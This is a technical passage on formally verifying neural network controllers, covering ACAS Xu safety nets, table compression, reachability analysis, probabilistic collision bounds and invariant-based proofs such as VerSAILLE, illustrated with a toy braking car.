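For any one network, the regions where these properties have been proved add up to less than 0.1% of the domain. Volume is a crude measure, because an intruder straight ahead matters much more than its share of the domain, one part in 40 million, suggests. But the proofs don't show that the networks behave acceptably in the rest of the domain, and even inside a proved region they establish only one condition. For example, a network that never advises "clear of conflict" in a region could still advise a turn in the wrong direction there.

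### Safety Nets

Covering the whole domain requires a specification for every cell. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) used the original table as the specification. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries of the table. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is also one the table gives for that box. For boxes where they could not prove this, they kept the table's entries and called this collection the safety net. In operation, a check module finds the box that contains the current input and uses the table entries if the box is in the safety net, or the network if it isn't.

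The zero-speed rule for the car works the same way. The network doesn't have to be correct everywhere, because a worse network only makes the stored table larger.

The verification ran in two passes. DeepPoly, a fast incomplete tool, took about 15 minutes. Two complete tools, Reluplex and Planet, then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided.

Damour and colleagues kept the number of boxes to 304,000 by fixing the separation time at zero and the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. Letting the speeds vary would have taken about 37 million boxes. They argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, which is a reasonable engineering judgement but leaves other speeds without a proof. The test for each box is also slightly weaker than exact agreement with the table. In 87% of the boxes the table gives a single advisory, so the network must give it too. In the rest,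 the network may switch between the permitted advisories at any point inside the box.

In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published a more systematic study, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical advisories. To do this, they ran each network on every grid point of the table and stored the inputs on which it was wrong, rather than proving anything about boxes. They trained and tested on the same data, which would normally be a mistake but is acceptable here because the network only has to memorise a finite table.

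| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit into the 512 megabytes of a current flight management computer. The VCAS networks are wrong at a larger share of points than the HCAS networks and have far more points, so stored exceptions make up 99.4% of the VCAS total. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink VCAS to about 20 MiB. They also caution that both systems are much smaller than the real ones. A full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, and HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second.

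### Between the grid points

The guarantee for HCAS and VCAS is that the output matches the table at every grid point. A network can be right at every grid point and still be badly wrong between them. Suppose someone checks the car's network at every whole metre, and the network contains three extra ReLUs:

v = ReLU(0.5x̂ − 1) + 20 · [ReLU(x̂ − 10) − 2 · ReLU(x̂ − 10.5) + ReLU(x̂ − 11)]

The bracket is zero up to 10 metres and from 11 metres onwards, so all the checks pass. At 10.5 metres it equals 0.5, which adds 10 metres per second to the speed. The car then drives at 14.25 metres per second towards an obstacle 10.5 metres away. No sound verifier could have certified the cell from 10 to 11 metres, and a complete verifier would have returned the counterexample.

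Christensen and colleagues avoid such spikes by replacing each input with the nearest grid point before it reaches the network, so the network runs only on inputs they have checked. The advisory for the nearest grid point may still be wrong for the aircraft's actual position. In HCAS, each angle has 41 grid values, which are 9° apart if evenly spaced. For an intruder 30,000 feet away, a 9° difference in bearing is a sideways distance of about 4,700 feet.

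The car remains safe when its distance estimate is rounded to the nearest metre. Rounding adds at most 0.5 metres to the camera's error, which is also at most 0.5 metres. With a total error of at most 1 metre, the estimate still satisfies x̂ ≤ 2x at every distance from 1 metre upwards. The contract can therefore include rounding as another source of error. An equivalent argument for HCAS would have to show that each advisory is acceptable throughout the region that rounds to its grid point. Christensen and colleagues leave the extension from points to intervals for future work.

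The correct advisory between grid points is unclear. Christensen and colleagues write that the original implementations interpolate between the scores of neighbouring grid points. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAS Xu as using the nearest grid point. The two rules can give different advisories near a boundary, so a safety argument that uses the table as its specification must state which rule applies.

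### Is the network necessary?

The case for Safety Nets depends on the table being too large to store on board. Boniol and colleagues greatly weakened that case in April 2026 by compressing the tables exactly with binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram represents a function as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, and it stores identical parts of the graph only once. Large regions of the ACAS Xu table share the same advisory, so much of the graph can be merged.

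ACAS Xu has five tables, one for each previous advisory, each with about 90 million states and taking up 944 megabytes. As diagrams compiled into C code, they take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, or 11.9 in total. Boniol and colleagues ran their own version of the gap check, confirming that every state has exactly one advisory. They also compared the generated code with every table entry. On four embedded processors, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks.

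HCAS and VCAS may not need even a decision diagram. They have about 2.15 million and 36.5 million grid points, so a plain array with one byte per point would store every advisory in 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both arrays are smaller than the Safety Nets, which take 4.76 and 222.83 MiB. The planned 20 MiB version for VCAS would still be slightly larger than an array with half a byte per point, which is enough to distinguish nine advisories. Christensen and colleagues report large savings because they compare their Safety Nets with a 4 GiB table for ACAS X, which covers many more states and stores scores as well as advisories.

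The best remaining argument for using a network is that it can supply those scores. When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one, so a component that returns only the winning advisory is not enough. The diagrams contain no scores, and Boniol and colleagues expect adding them to make the diagrams much larger. But Christensen and colleagues discarded the scores when they trained their Safety Nets to pick the winning advisory, so those networks don't help here either.

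Exact diagrams also make the original networks easier to judge. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where it was a turn. An average over the whole domain hides this difference, because most of the domain is "clear of conflict".

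Boniol and colleagues then checked the ten properties from 2017 on the tables themselves and found that four fail for some previous advisories. They conclude that it is unclear whether the table or the properties should be the ground truth. This disagreement is smaller than it looks. The property that forbids strong turns at large vertical separation fails only after a weak turn, and Katz and colleagues tested it only after "clear of conflict". The property that requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left also fails only for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues did not test. The other two properties concern the score for "clear of conflict". The diagrams contain no scores, so it is hard to know what condition Boniol and colleagues checked.

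One of the 2017 failures looks like a genuine fault in a network. If the previous advisory was "weak left", the vertical separation is large and the intruder is in a certain region, the next advisory should be "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues found a counterexample in the network, but the table has none.

For a single intruder and a table of this size, an exact table is therefore simpler than a network, and the safety argument doesn't have to account for a network's behavior. The argument would still not show whether following the advisories prevents collisions, which depends on how the aircraft move. This option exists only because someone could compute the right answer for every state in advance, and no such table exists for camera images.

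### Tiling the states behind an image

The images that a camera can take of one simple scene may depend on only a few variables, even though the space of all possible images is far too large to divide into cells. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) divides the space of those variables into cells instead of the pixel space.

Their network looks at a 32 × 32 image of a road and estimates the camera's sideways offset from the centre line and its viewing angle. The scene is artificial, with a straight road, three painted lines and a black sky. The offset ranges from −40 to 40 units, where one unit is roughly 5 centimetres, and the angle from −60° to 60°. Cells of 0.1 units by 0.1° give 960,000 tiles. For each tile, their algorithm, Tiler, works as follows:

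1. Take the range of true values, from l to u, directly from the tile's edges.
2. Trace the line of sight of each pixel to find the darkest and brightest value it can have for any camera position in the tile. These ranges form a box that contains every image from that tile.
3. Use mixed-integer programming to find the lowest and highest outputs, l′ and u′, that the network can give for any image in the box.
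4. Bound the error by max(u′ − l, u − l′), the largest possible difference between an output and a true value.

The result covers the whole state space because every camera position lies in some tile, and the image from that position lies in the tile's box. The largest error bound over all tiles was 12.66 units for the offset, or about 63 centimetres, and 7.13° for the angle. Yang and Rinard ran the network on sample images and found errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08°, so the bounds are not wildly pessimistic. For 99% of the state space, the bound on the offset error was below 2.65 units, or 13 centimetres. Such a bound has the same form as the car's contract, in which the estimate is always within 0.5 metres of the truth.

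Some looseness comes from the method itself. Even a perfect network would get an error bound equal to the width of the tile, and each box contains many images that no camera position could produce. Smaller tiles reduce both effects and do not always increase total solving time. Yang and Rinard tried widths from 0.05 to 0.8 and found that total solving time was lowest at around 0.2. Narrower tiles meant more problems to solve, while wider ones left so many ReLUs undecided that each problem became much harder.

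The run with 960,000 tiles took about 15 hours on 40 processors. Adding brightness as a third variable with 100 intervals would take the same processors about two months, if each tile took as long as before. The proof also depends on the formula that turns a camera position into an image. A photograph of a real road, with a shadow or a worn line, may lie outside all the boxes, and the error bound would then not apply to it.

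## Following the cells through the system's dynamics

A certificate for one cell covers one decision. After that decision the system may be in another cell, and a collision may still be dozens of decisions away. To make a claim about whole runs, an engineer has to work out which cells can follow which. This is reachability analysis, and over cells it works as follows:

1. Mark every cell in which a run can start.
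2. For each marked cell, use a verifier to find every action the network can take somewhere in the cell.
3. Push the cell through the dynamics. For each of those actions, bound the states the system can be in one step later.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps those states.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a round marks nothing new or marks an unsafe cell.

Every real run stays inside marked cells. If the procedure stops without marking an unsafe cell, no run of any length reaches one. If it marks an unsafe cell, the system may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose.

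### The braking car as a set of cells

Suppose again that the camera is off by at most 0.5 metres, and that the analysis treats all true distances from 50 to 100 metres as one cell. The estimate is then between 49.5 and 100.5 metres, so the speed is between 23.75 and 49.25 metres per second. One second later, the car is at least 50 − 49.25 = 0.75 metres from the obstacle and at most 100 − 23.75 = 76.25 metres from it. Since 0.75 metres is less than 1 metre, the analysis raises an alarm.

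The alarm is false, because the lower bound combines a car at 50 metres with the speed of a car at 100 metres. Splitting the cell at 75 metres removes the alarm. The lower bound is then 13.25 metres for the nearer half and 25.75 metres for the farther half.

The computed range is an over-approximation, so it contains every state the car can reach and some that it can't. It can therefore cause false alarms but can never hide a collision. For this car, a cell w metres wide adds at most w/2 metres of error at each end of the range. Halving the width halves the error but doubles the number of cells.

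The eight cells from the previous section are narrow enough, once shifted by 0.5 metres to turn estimates into true distances:

| Distance now (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance one second later (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 2.5 to 4.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 1 to 4.5 |
| 4.5 to 8.5 | 1 to 3.5 | 1 to 7.5 |
| 8.5 to 16.5 | 3 to 7.5 | 1 to 13.5 |
| 16.5 to 32.5 | 7 to 15.5 | 1 to 25.5 |
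| 32.5 to 64.5 | 15 to 31.5 | 1 to 49.5 |
| 64.5 to 100 | 31 to 49.25 | 15.25 to 69 |

If the car starts in the last cell, the first round marks the three cells between 8.5 and 64.5 metres, and the second round marks the remaining four. The third round marks nothing new. No cell leads to a distance below 1 metre, so the car is safe.

The table also permits runs that can't happen. According to the last row, a car could stay beyond 64.5 metres forever, whereas the real car is within 51.25 metres after one second. That doesn't matter for proving x ≥ 1, but nobody could use this table to prove that the car ever gets close to the obstacle.

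### Collision avoidance, second by second

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied this procedure to VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, called VCAS and HCAS in the Safety Nets study. The unsafe cells represent near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

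For VerticalCAS they used 653,600 cells. These cover the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own vertical rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, which counts down from 40 seconds. The verifier ReluVal took 5.54 processor-hours to find the possible advisories in every cell. In each round they also marked the cells at the edge of the altitude range, because an intruder can appear late from above or below.

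The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot's acceleration stays within some tolerance of a nominal value. With no tolerance, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when the countdown ends, and the set of marked cells stops changing 29 seconds later. With a tolerance of 5 ft/s² (about 40% of the nominal 12.2 ft/s² for an initial climb or descent), the guaranteed separation is 101 feet, one foot more than the limit, and with a tolerance of 6 ft/s² the proof fails.

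A pilot delay of three seconds also breaks the proof, even with no tolerance. Suppose the network advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The aircraft passes above the intruder, the network switches to "climb", and the pilot now follows the old advice to descend. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a rule outside the network that forbids a second reversal.

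The proof for HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours. It guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet, but under much narrower assumptions. It assumes that the aircraft fly at exactly 200 and 185 feet per second, the intruder flies straight, and the pilot turns at exactly the advised rate. When the turn rate was allowed to vary slightly, a collision became reachable in the analysis. Retraining the networks to alert more readily allowed the proof to hold with a variation of 0.2° per second. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5% or with two equally fast aircraft. They point out that the method cannot succeed if the intruder has as much control as the aircraft it threatens, because the analysis includes an intruder that deliberately chases that aircraft.

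Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, object that this analysis checks for collisions only once per second, so it could miss one between checks. The objection makes little difference to the HorizontalCAS result, because the aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second and every moment is within half a second of a check. The distance between them can therefore be at most 193 feet less than at the nearest check, which still leaves over 850 feet.

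Clavière and colleagues covered every instant in their own analysis of the ACAS Xu prototype networks by using validated simulation, a numerical method that encloses all solutions of a differential equation over a time interval. In their model, each advisory takes effect one second after the controller reads the state. Encounters start when an intruder comes within 8,000 feet at the same altitude. The drone flies at a constant 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant 600.

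They divided the starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells and followed each one for up to 20 seconds. They tracked the computed boxes directly, which avoids the outward rounding to whole cells that a fixed grid requires. But each box can lead to several advisories, each producing new boxes, so they merged boxes to keep at most five at a time. If the proof failed for a starting cell, they split the cell into eight and tried again, up to twice. After 12 days they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe, but only around 75% for intruders approaching from the left or right. The analysis doesn't show whether the unproved states lead to collisions.

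### Working backwards from collisions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to cover the full range of speeds and distances for the same networks by making two changes.

One is state quantisation. As with the Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, the system rounds its state to a grid before each decision. Here it rounds the relative position, heading and speeds. Running the network once at each grid point then replaces verification, whatever the network's size or architecture.

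The other is to search backwards:

1. Cover all collision states with small sets. A grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5° gives 1,267,200 of them, counting each possible last advisory and whether the altitude gap is closing.
2. For each set, compute the states one second earlier. This is exact, because for a fixed turn rate the motion is linear in the positions and velocity components and can run in reverse.
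3. Run the network on the grid points there, and keep only the states where it gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat. If no states remain, no run ends in that collision set. If some remaining state is more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, there is a complete run from a harmless start to a collision.

For the braking car, this search would end immediately, because no distance of 1 metre or more leads to one below 1 metre.

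A collision found this way could be an artefact of rounding, so Bak and Tran reran the encounter from the same starting state with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft did not collide, they would refine the grid and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a safety proof for the quantised system or with a collision in the original one.

Their assumptions favour the networks. Sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A safety proof under these conditions would be weak, but a collision would be strong evidence against the networks, since neither noise nor an aggressive intruder could have caused it. The search usually found a collision within a minute, and that collision also occurred in the original system.

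In one such encounter, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises right turns from the moment the intruder is in range, and 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, but range may not be the main problem, because the drone flies almost 7,900 feet in those 56 seconds and only has to end up 500 feet from the intruder.

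In a worse encounter, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the drone, flying at 114 feet per second, is already moving out of its path. Based on their initial positions and velocities, the two aircraft would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both kept flying straight. But the network advises the drone to turn right, back into the intruder's path, and they come within 254 feet of each other, so the safety system causes this collision.

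In a third collision, with a slow intruder, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the end, just as the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the drone, where the input angle wraps from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input the likely cause.

Random simulation would have missed some of these cases. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude produced an average of 17 collisions each, or about one in 88,000 encounters. Across 150 million simulations, no colliding intruder flew slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

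Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covers only the quantised system. It also checks for collisions only once per second, which is a more serious gap here than for HorizontalCAS because two aircraft can approach each other at 2,400 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in under half a second. Bak and Tran say the analysis could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the sets. With the speeds from the HorizontalCAS study, the backward search took 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, which is at most a little over two processor-hours, compared with 227. This result also covers only the quantised system.

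The Reluplex researchers had proved that these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. The collisions do not contradict that proof. In the first encounter, the network advises a turn at every decision after the intruder comes into range, as such a property requires, and the drone still collides. Whether a turn is safe depends on where both aircraft go afterwards, which a property of single decisions does not cover. Proving more such properties, or proving them on more of the domain, would not have made this system safe.

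### Bounding the probability of a collision

Reachability analysis treats every possible disturbance as equally important. If one absurd sequence of accelerations leads to a collision, the proof fails, however unlikely the sequence. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead computed an upper bound on the probability of a collision for VerticalCAS. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.)

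Their model gives each acceleration a probability. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate up, accelerate down or hold its vertical rate. The pilot responds a second late and, after a climb or descend advisory, accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. The bound P(c) is 1 for every collision cell. For any other cell c it is

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)

where A(c) contains the advisories the network can give in the cell, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Cᵢ contains the cells that outcome i can reach. Suppose a cell has one advisory, with three outcomes of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they can reach have bounds of 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The cell's bound is then 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11.

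Both maxima make the bound pessimistic, so the researchers split cells where each one matters most. They first split cells that allow several advisories. In a simplified version with a fixed intruder descent rate, this gave 340,000 cells and a useless bound of 1.0. They then split cells whose possible successors had very different bounds, which reduced the bound to 0.0305 with 8.9 million cells. Splitting cells where the choice of advisory made a large difference reduced it further to 0.0268 with 12 million cells. A uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed 236 million.

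For the full model, the probability of a collision is at most 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The computation took about ten days. The 0.0605 bound is for the worst starting state, with a pilot who often does the opposite of what the system advises. In the slices of the state space that Katz and colleagues plotted, simulations and the original table gave similar probabilities, so much of the risk probably comes from the assumed behaviour of the aircraft. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities assumed for that behaviour.

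### More decisions, looser bounds

Tools that follow a system for a fixed time avoid rounding to a grid, but their claims cover only that time. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which five such tools attempted 12 closed-loop benchmarks. In the 2026 edition by Sasaki and colleagues, the car-following benchmark covers 50 decisions over five seconds. If the car made a hundred decisions per second, those 50 decisions would cover only half a second.

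Grids have no horizon, but they also become less accurate when decisions are frequent. Suppose a car moves at 5 metres per second through cells 1 metre wide. With one decision per second, rounding to whole cells adds less than a metre of error at the near end. With a hundred decisions per second, the car moves 5 centimetres between decisions, but the analysis marks the next whole cell as reachable each time, so it concludes that the car can cover 100 metres in one second.

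ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak measured this effect in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), on a version of the TaxiNet taxiing system with 16,384 cells and a generative model in place of the camera. With one decision per second, they could show for 90% of cells that the aircraft stays on the runway. That share fell to 76% at ten decisions per second and to zero at a hundred. Faster control normally makes an aircraft easier to keep on course, so this decline comes from the analysis.

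To fix this, they assume that the controller acts continuously. In each cell they replace the network with a linear function plus an error margin, then apply a reachability tool for differential equations. This raises the share to 84%. The result is a proof only if the network stays within the margin, which they had estimated from samples. When they tried to verify this with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, the tools reached no answer for about 80% of cells, even with the time limit for α,β-CROWN raised to 12 hours. In a few other cells, the tools found real violations about 5% beyond the margin. Widening the margins by 10% reduced the share only to 83%, but most cells remained undecided, so neither figure is proven yet.

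## Proving safety for unlimited time from single-step checks

Reachability analysis works out where a system can go, one round at a time. An engineer who can name in advance a set of states that the system never leaves needs to check only one step. Such a set is an inductive invariant. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, list the three conditions it has to meet:

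1. Every starting state is in the set.
2. From any state in the set, one step always leads to a state in the set.
3. No state in the set is unsafe.

A run then starts in the set, is still there after one step, and so after two steps, and after any number.

For the braking car, the set is x ≥ 1. Every starting distance from 1 to 100 metres is in it and no collision is, so only the second condition needs a verifier. If the camera is off by at most 0.5 metres, the verifier searches for an x and an x̂ that satisfy all of the following:

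x ≥ 1
x − 0.5 ≤ x̂ ≤ x + 0.5
v > x − 1, where v = ReLU(0.5x̂ − 1)

If this query is unsatisfiable, the car never hits the obstacle, however long it drives. Unsatisfiability is easy to confirm by hand. The estimate is at most x + 0.5, so the speed is at most the larger of 0.5x − 0.75 and zero, and neither exceeds x − 1 when x ≥ 1. This one query replaces the eight-row table and its three rounds of marking.

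The query compares the network's output with the true distance, which is not one of the network's inputs. Zhou and Tripakis found in 2023 that verifiers typically could not handle such comparisons. The cersyve benchmark avoids this problem by including the dynamics in the network file.

### A failed check is not a crash

If the camera's error can reach 1.5 metres, the query becomes satisfiable. At x = 1.2 the estimate may be 2.7, so the network commands 0.35 metres per second and the car ends up 0.85 metres from the obstacle, outside the set. The car is still safe, and the check fails only because the engineer picked the wrong set. The same algebra shows that x ≥ 0.5 is an inductive invariant, so the car never gets closer than half a metre to the obstacle.

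The safety property itself rarely works as the invariant for a vehicle with momentum. A car 1 metre from an obstacle and moving towards it at 20 metres per second satisfies x > 0, but no controller can prevent a collision. If its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop, or 40 metres at that speed. The invariant therefore has to involve speed as well as distance, and it is usually nonlinear.

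### Envelopes and VerSAILLE

Control engineers have worked out such invariants for many systems, often together with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state but not which of them to take. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method for reusing these proofs for neural networks.

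Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for programs that mix computation with continuous motion. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce it with a toy car much like the braking car. Adapted to the braking car, the safety claim for an envelope is:

x ≥ 1 → [(v := ∗; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ x − 1); t := 0; x′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1)\*] x ≥ 1

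The command v := ∗ picks any speed, and the test after the question mark keeps only speeds from 0 to x − 1. The car then moves at that speed for at most one second. The final star repeats these steps any number of times, and the square brackets mean that x ≥ 1 holds after every possible run. Because the motion may stop at any moment within the second, the claim also covers the times between decisions.

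VerSAILLE has four steps:

1. Prove the envelope safe in dL, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, or take an existing proof.
2. Derive a monitor formula from the envelope with a method called ModelPlex. The formula relates the current state to the chosen action and is true only for actions the envelope allows. For the car it is essentially 0 ≤ v ≤ x − 1.
3. Ask a verifier for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's action violates the monitor formula.
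4. If no such state exists, conclude that the system with the network in control is safe.

The soundness theorem, which applies to any network with ReLU, sigmoid or similar activations, justifies the last step. If a sound verifier returns "unsatisfiable", the safety property proved for the envelope also holds for the network, for runs of any length. The proof constructs a dL program that behaves exactly like the network. The envelope allows every step this program takes from inside the invariant, so the program is also safe. Nobody has to load the network into the theorem prover, and after retraining only the third step needs repeating.

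The theorem does not imply that a system is unsafe when its network fails the check. A counterexample shows only that the network leaves the envelope in at least one state in the invariant. The system may never reach that state, or the action may be harmless even though the envelope forbids it.

### Splitting a nonlinear query

The third step is difficult because of formulas like v²/10. Standard verifiers accept only linear constraints, arranged in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, which translates a nonlinear query into many linear ones:

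1. Bound each nonlinear expression above and below with straight-line pieces.
2. Divide the input space into regions according to which input constraints hold there, and discard impossible combinations.
3. For each region, collect all the unsafe outputs into a single query, so that the verifier analyses each region only once.
4. Have the verifier return every counterexample region, meaning a part of the input space that contains a counterexample and on which the network is linear.
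5. Check each counterexample region against the original nonlinear formula with an SMT solver, and discard false alarms.

The last step keeps the method complete. Suppose a car must keep x ≥ v²/10, and that for distances from 20 to 26 metres no ReLU changes state and the network commands v = 0.5x + 3. Between 10 and 20 metres per second, the straight line 3v − 20 lies above v²/10, so Mosaic could test x ≥ 3v − 20 instead. That test fails at 24 metres, where the speed is 15 metres per second and the line sets the minimum distance at 25 metres, although the true minimum is only 22.5. The solver then substitutes the network's linear formula and checks x ≥ (0.5x + 3)²/10, which has one variable and holds from 20 to 26 metres. The network may have hundreds of ReLUs, but the solver never needs more variables than the network has inputs.

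The straight-line bounds can add false counterexamples but cannot remove real ones, and the solver then removes exactly the false ones. Teuber and colleagues prove that, for bounded inputs and outputs and piecewise linear networks, Mosaic reports "unsafe" if and only if a real violation exists. The worst-case running time is exponential in the number of ReLUs and constraints, and doubly exponential in the number of inputs.

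### Vertical collision avoidance

For their main test, VerticalCAS, they took the envelope and invariant from an earlier dL proof about ACAS X by Jeannin and colleagues. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons, for a total of 270 ReLUs. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, with height differences up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of the own aircraft up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

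| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
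| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one unsafe case, the pilot is following an advisory to climb when the network switches to advising a descent. Six seconds later, the aircraft come within the near-collision limits. The first counterexample region appeared after 2 to 83 minutes, so most of the running time went into listing the rest.

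The six failures out of eight probably don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier proof that VerticalCAS is safe against level intruders. Their proof covered only states that the system could reach from its starting cells, whereas this check covers every state in the invariant, including some that the network may never lead to. They also assumed a pilot who stays close to a nominal acceleration, while the envelope requires only a minimum acceleration, a quarter or a third of gravity depending on the advisory.

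The two safe results have important limits. Like the earlier dL proof, the analysis leaves out "clear of conflict", the advisory that puts no restriction on the pilot. If the network wrongly issues it before a collision, the proof doesn't cover the error. Teuber and colleagues also searched part of the space in which the intruder climbs or descends too, and there they found counterexamples for "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well. For these counterexamples, they took the advised vertical speed to be relative to the intruder, which is one of two possible readings.

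The proof for "do not climb" depended on the exact solver check, because the straight-line bounds alone produced false counterexamples. Mosaic's splitting also mattered because it reduced the number of queries. In the case with the previous advisory "strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min", naive rewriting could give up to 39 trillion queries, nearly all of which combine constraints that no real state satisfies. Discarding those leaves about 66,700, and grouping the rest by input region leaves about 19,000.

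### Comparison with time-bounded tools

Teuber and colleagues also trained a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs. The invariant is that the car can still avoid hitting the car ahead by braking fully. About 3% of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions. They retrained it twice, starting roughly 13% of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. The retrained network was safe except within 0.08 distance units of the car ahead, where they suggest using an emergency braking controller.

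Verification took 124 seconds. Four tools for time-bounded reachability were run on just 0.009% of the same state space. Only NNV succeeded, and it needed 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving. The comparison favours VerSAILLE because it starts from an invariant that the other tools lack. The car is also unrealistic, with a maximum braking of 100, which would be about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

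Another network steered a simulated airship through random gusts for 30,000 time steps without crashing, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare that neither training nor testing had produced them.

### Splitting the step between two tools

Zhou and Tripakis check an invariant without a dL proof by dividing each step at the point where the network hands over its command. They look for an intermediate condition, which they call a bridge, such that

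invariant and network ⇒ bridge
bridge and dynamics ⇒ invariant after one step

A network verifier checks the first line and an SMT solver checks the second. The bridge must include the state as well as the command. For the braking car, "v is between 0 and 49.25" is true but useless, because it allows 49.25 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre. A useful bridge pairs distances with speeds, for example "from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, v is at most 0.5".

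Their algorithm finds the pairs automatically. It starts with the whole invariant as one cell, bounds the network's output there, and uses the solver to check whether every possible next state is still in the invariant. If the check is inconclusive, it cuts the cell in half along each dimension. Unlike reachability analysis, the algorithm does not have to determine which cell comes next, so the error from rounding to whole cells cannot build up from step to step.

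They tested the algorithm on an object moving through a two-dimensional maze, with networks from 2 × 32 to 2 × 1,024 neurons. It finished every check within six seconds. When given the whole condition at once, the SMT solver Z3 took up to 50 minutes on the smaller networks and reached the one-hour limit on every network larger than 2 × 56. The algorithm rejected one 2 × 128 network because its steps could leave the proposed set. As with the car and its 1.5-metre camera error, a different invariant might still prove that network safe.

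The largest of these networks has 2,048 neurons, compared with 270 for each VerticalCAS network, but the problem is much easier. It has two inputs, the dynamics are a single addition or multiplication, and the invariant is a rectangle that Zhou and Tripakis supplied by hand.

### When nobody knows the invariant

A barrier certificate describes an invariant set with a function B of the state that is at least zero inside the set and negative outside it. For the braking car, B(x) = x − 1 works. If nobody can write B by hand, one can train a neural network to represent it and verify the result before the system operates. This needs no existing theory of the system, but it adds a second network to the proof.

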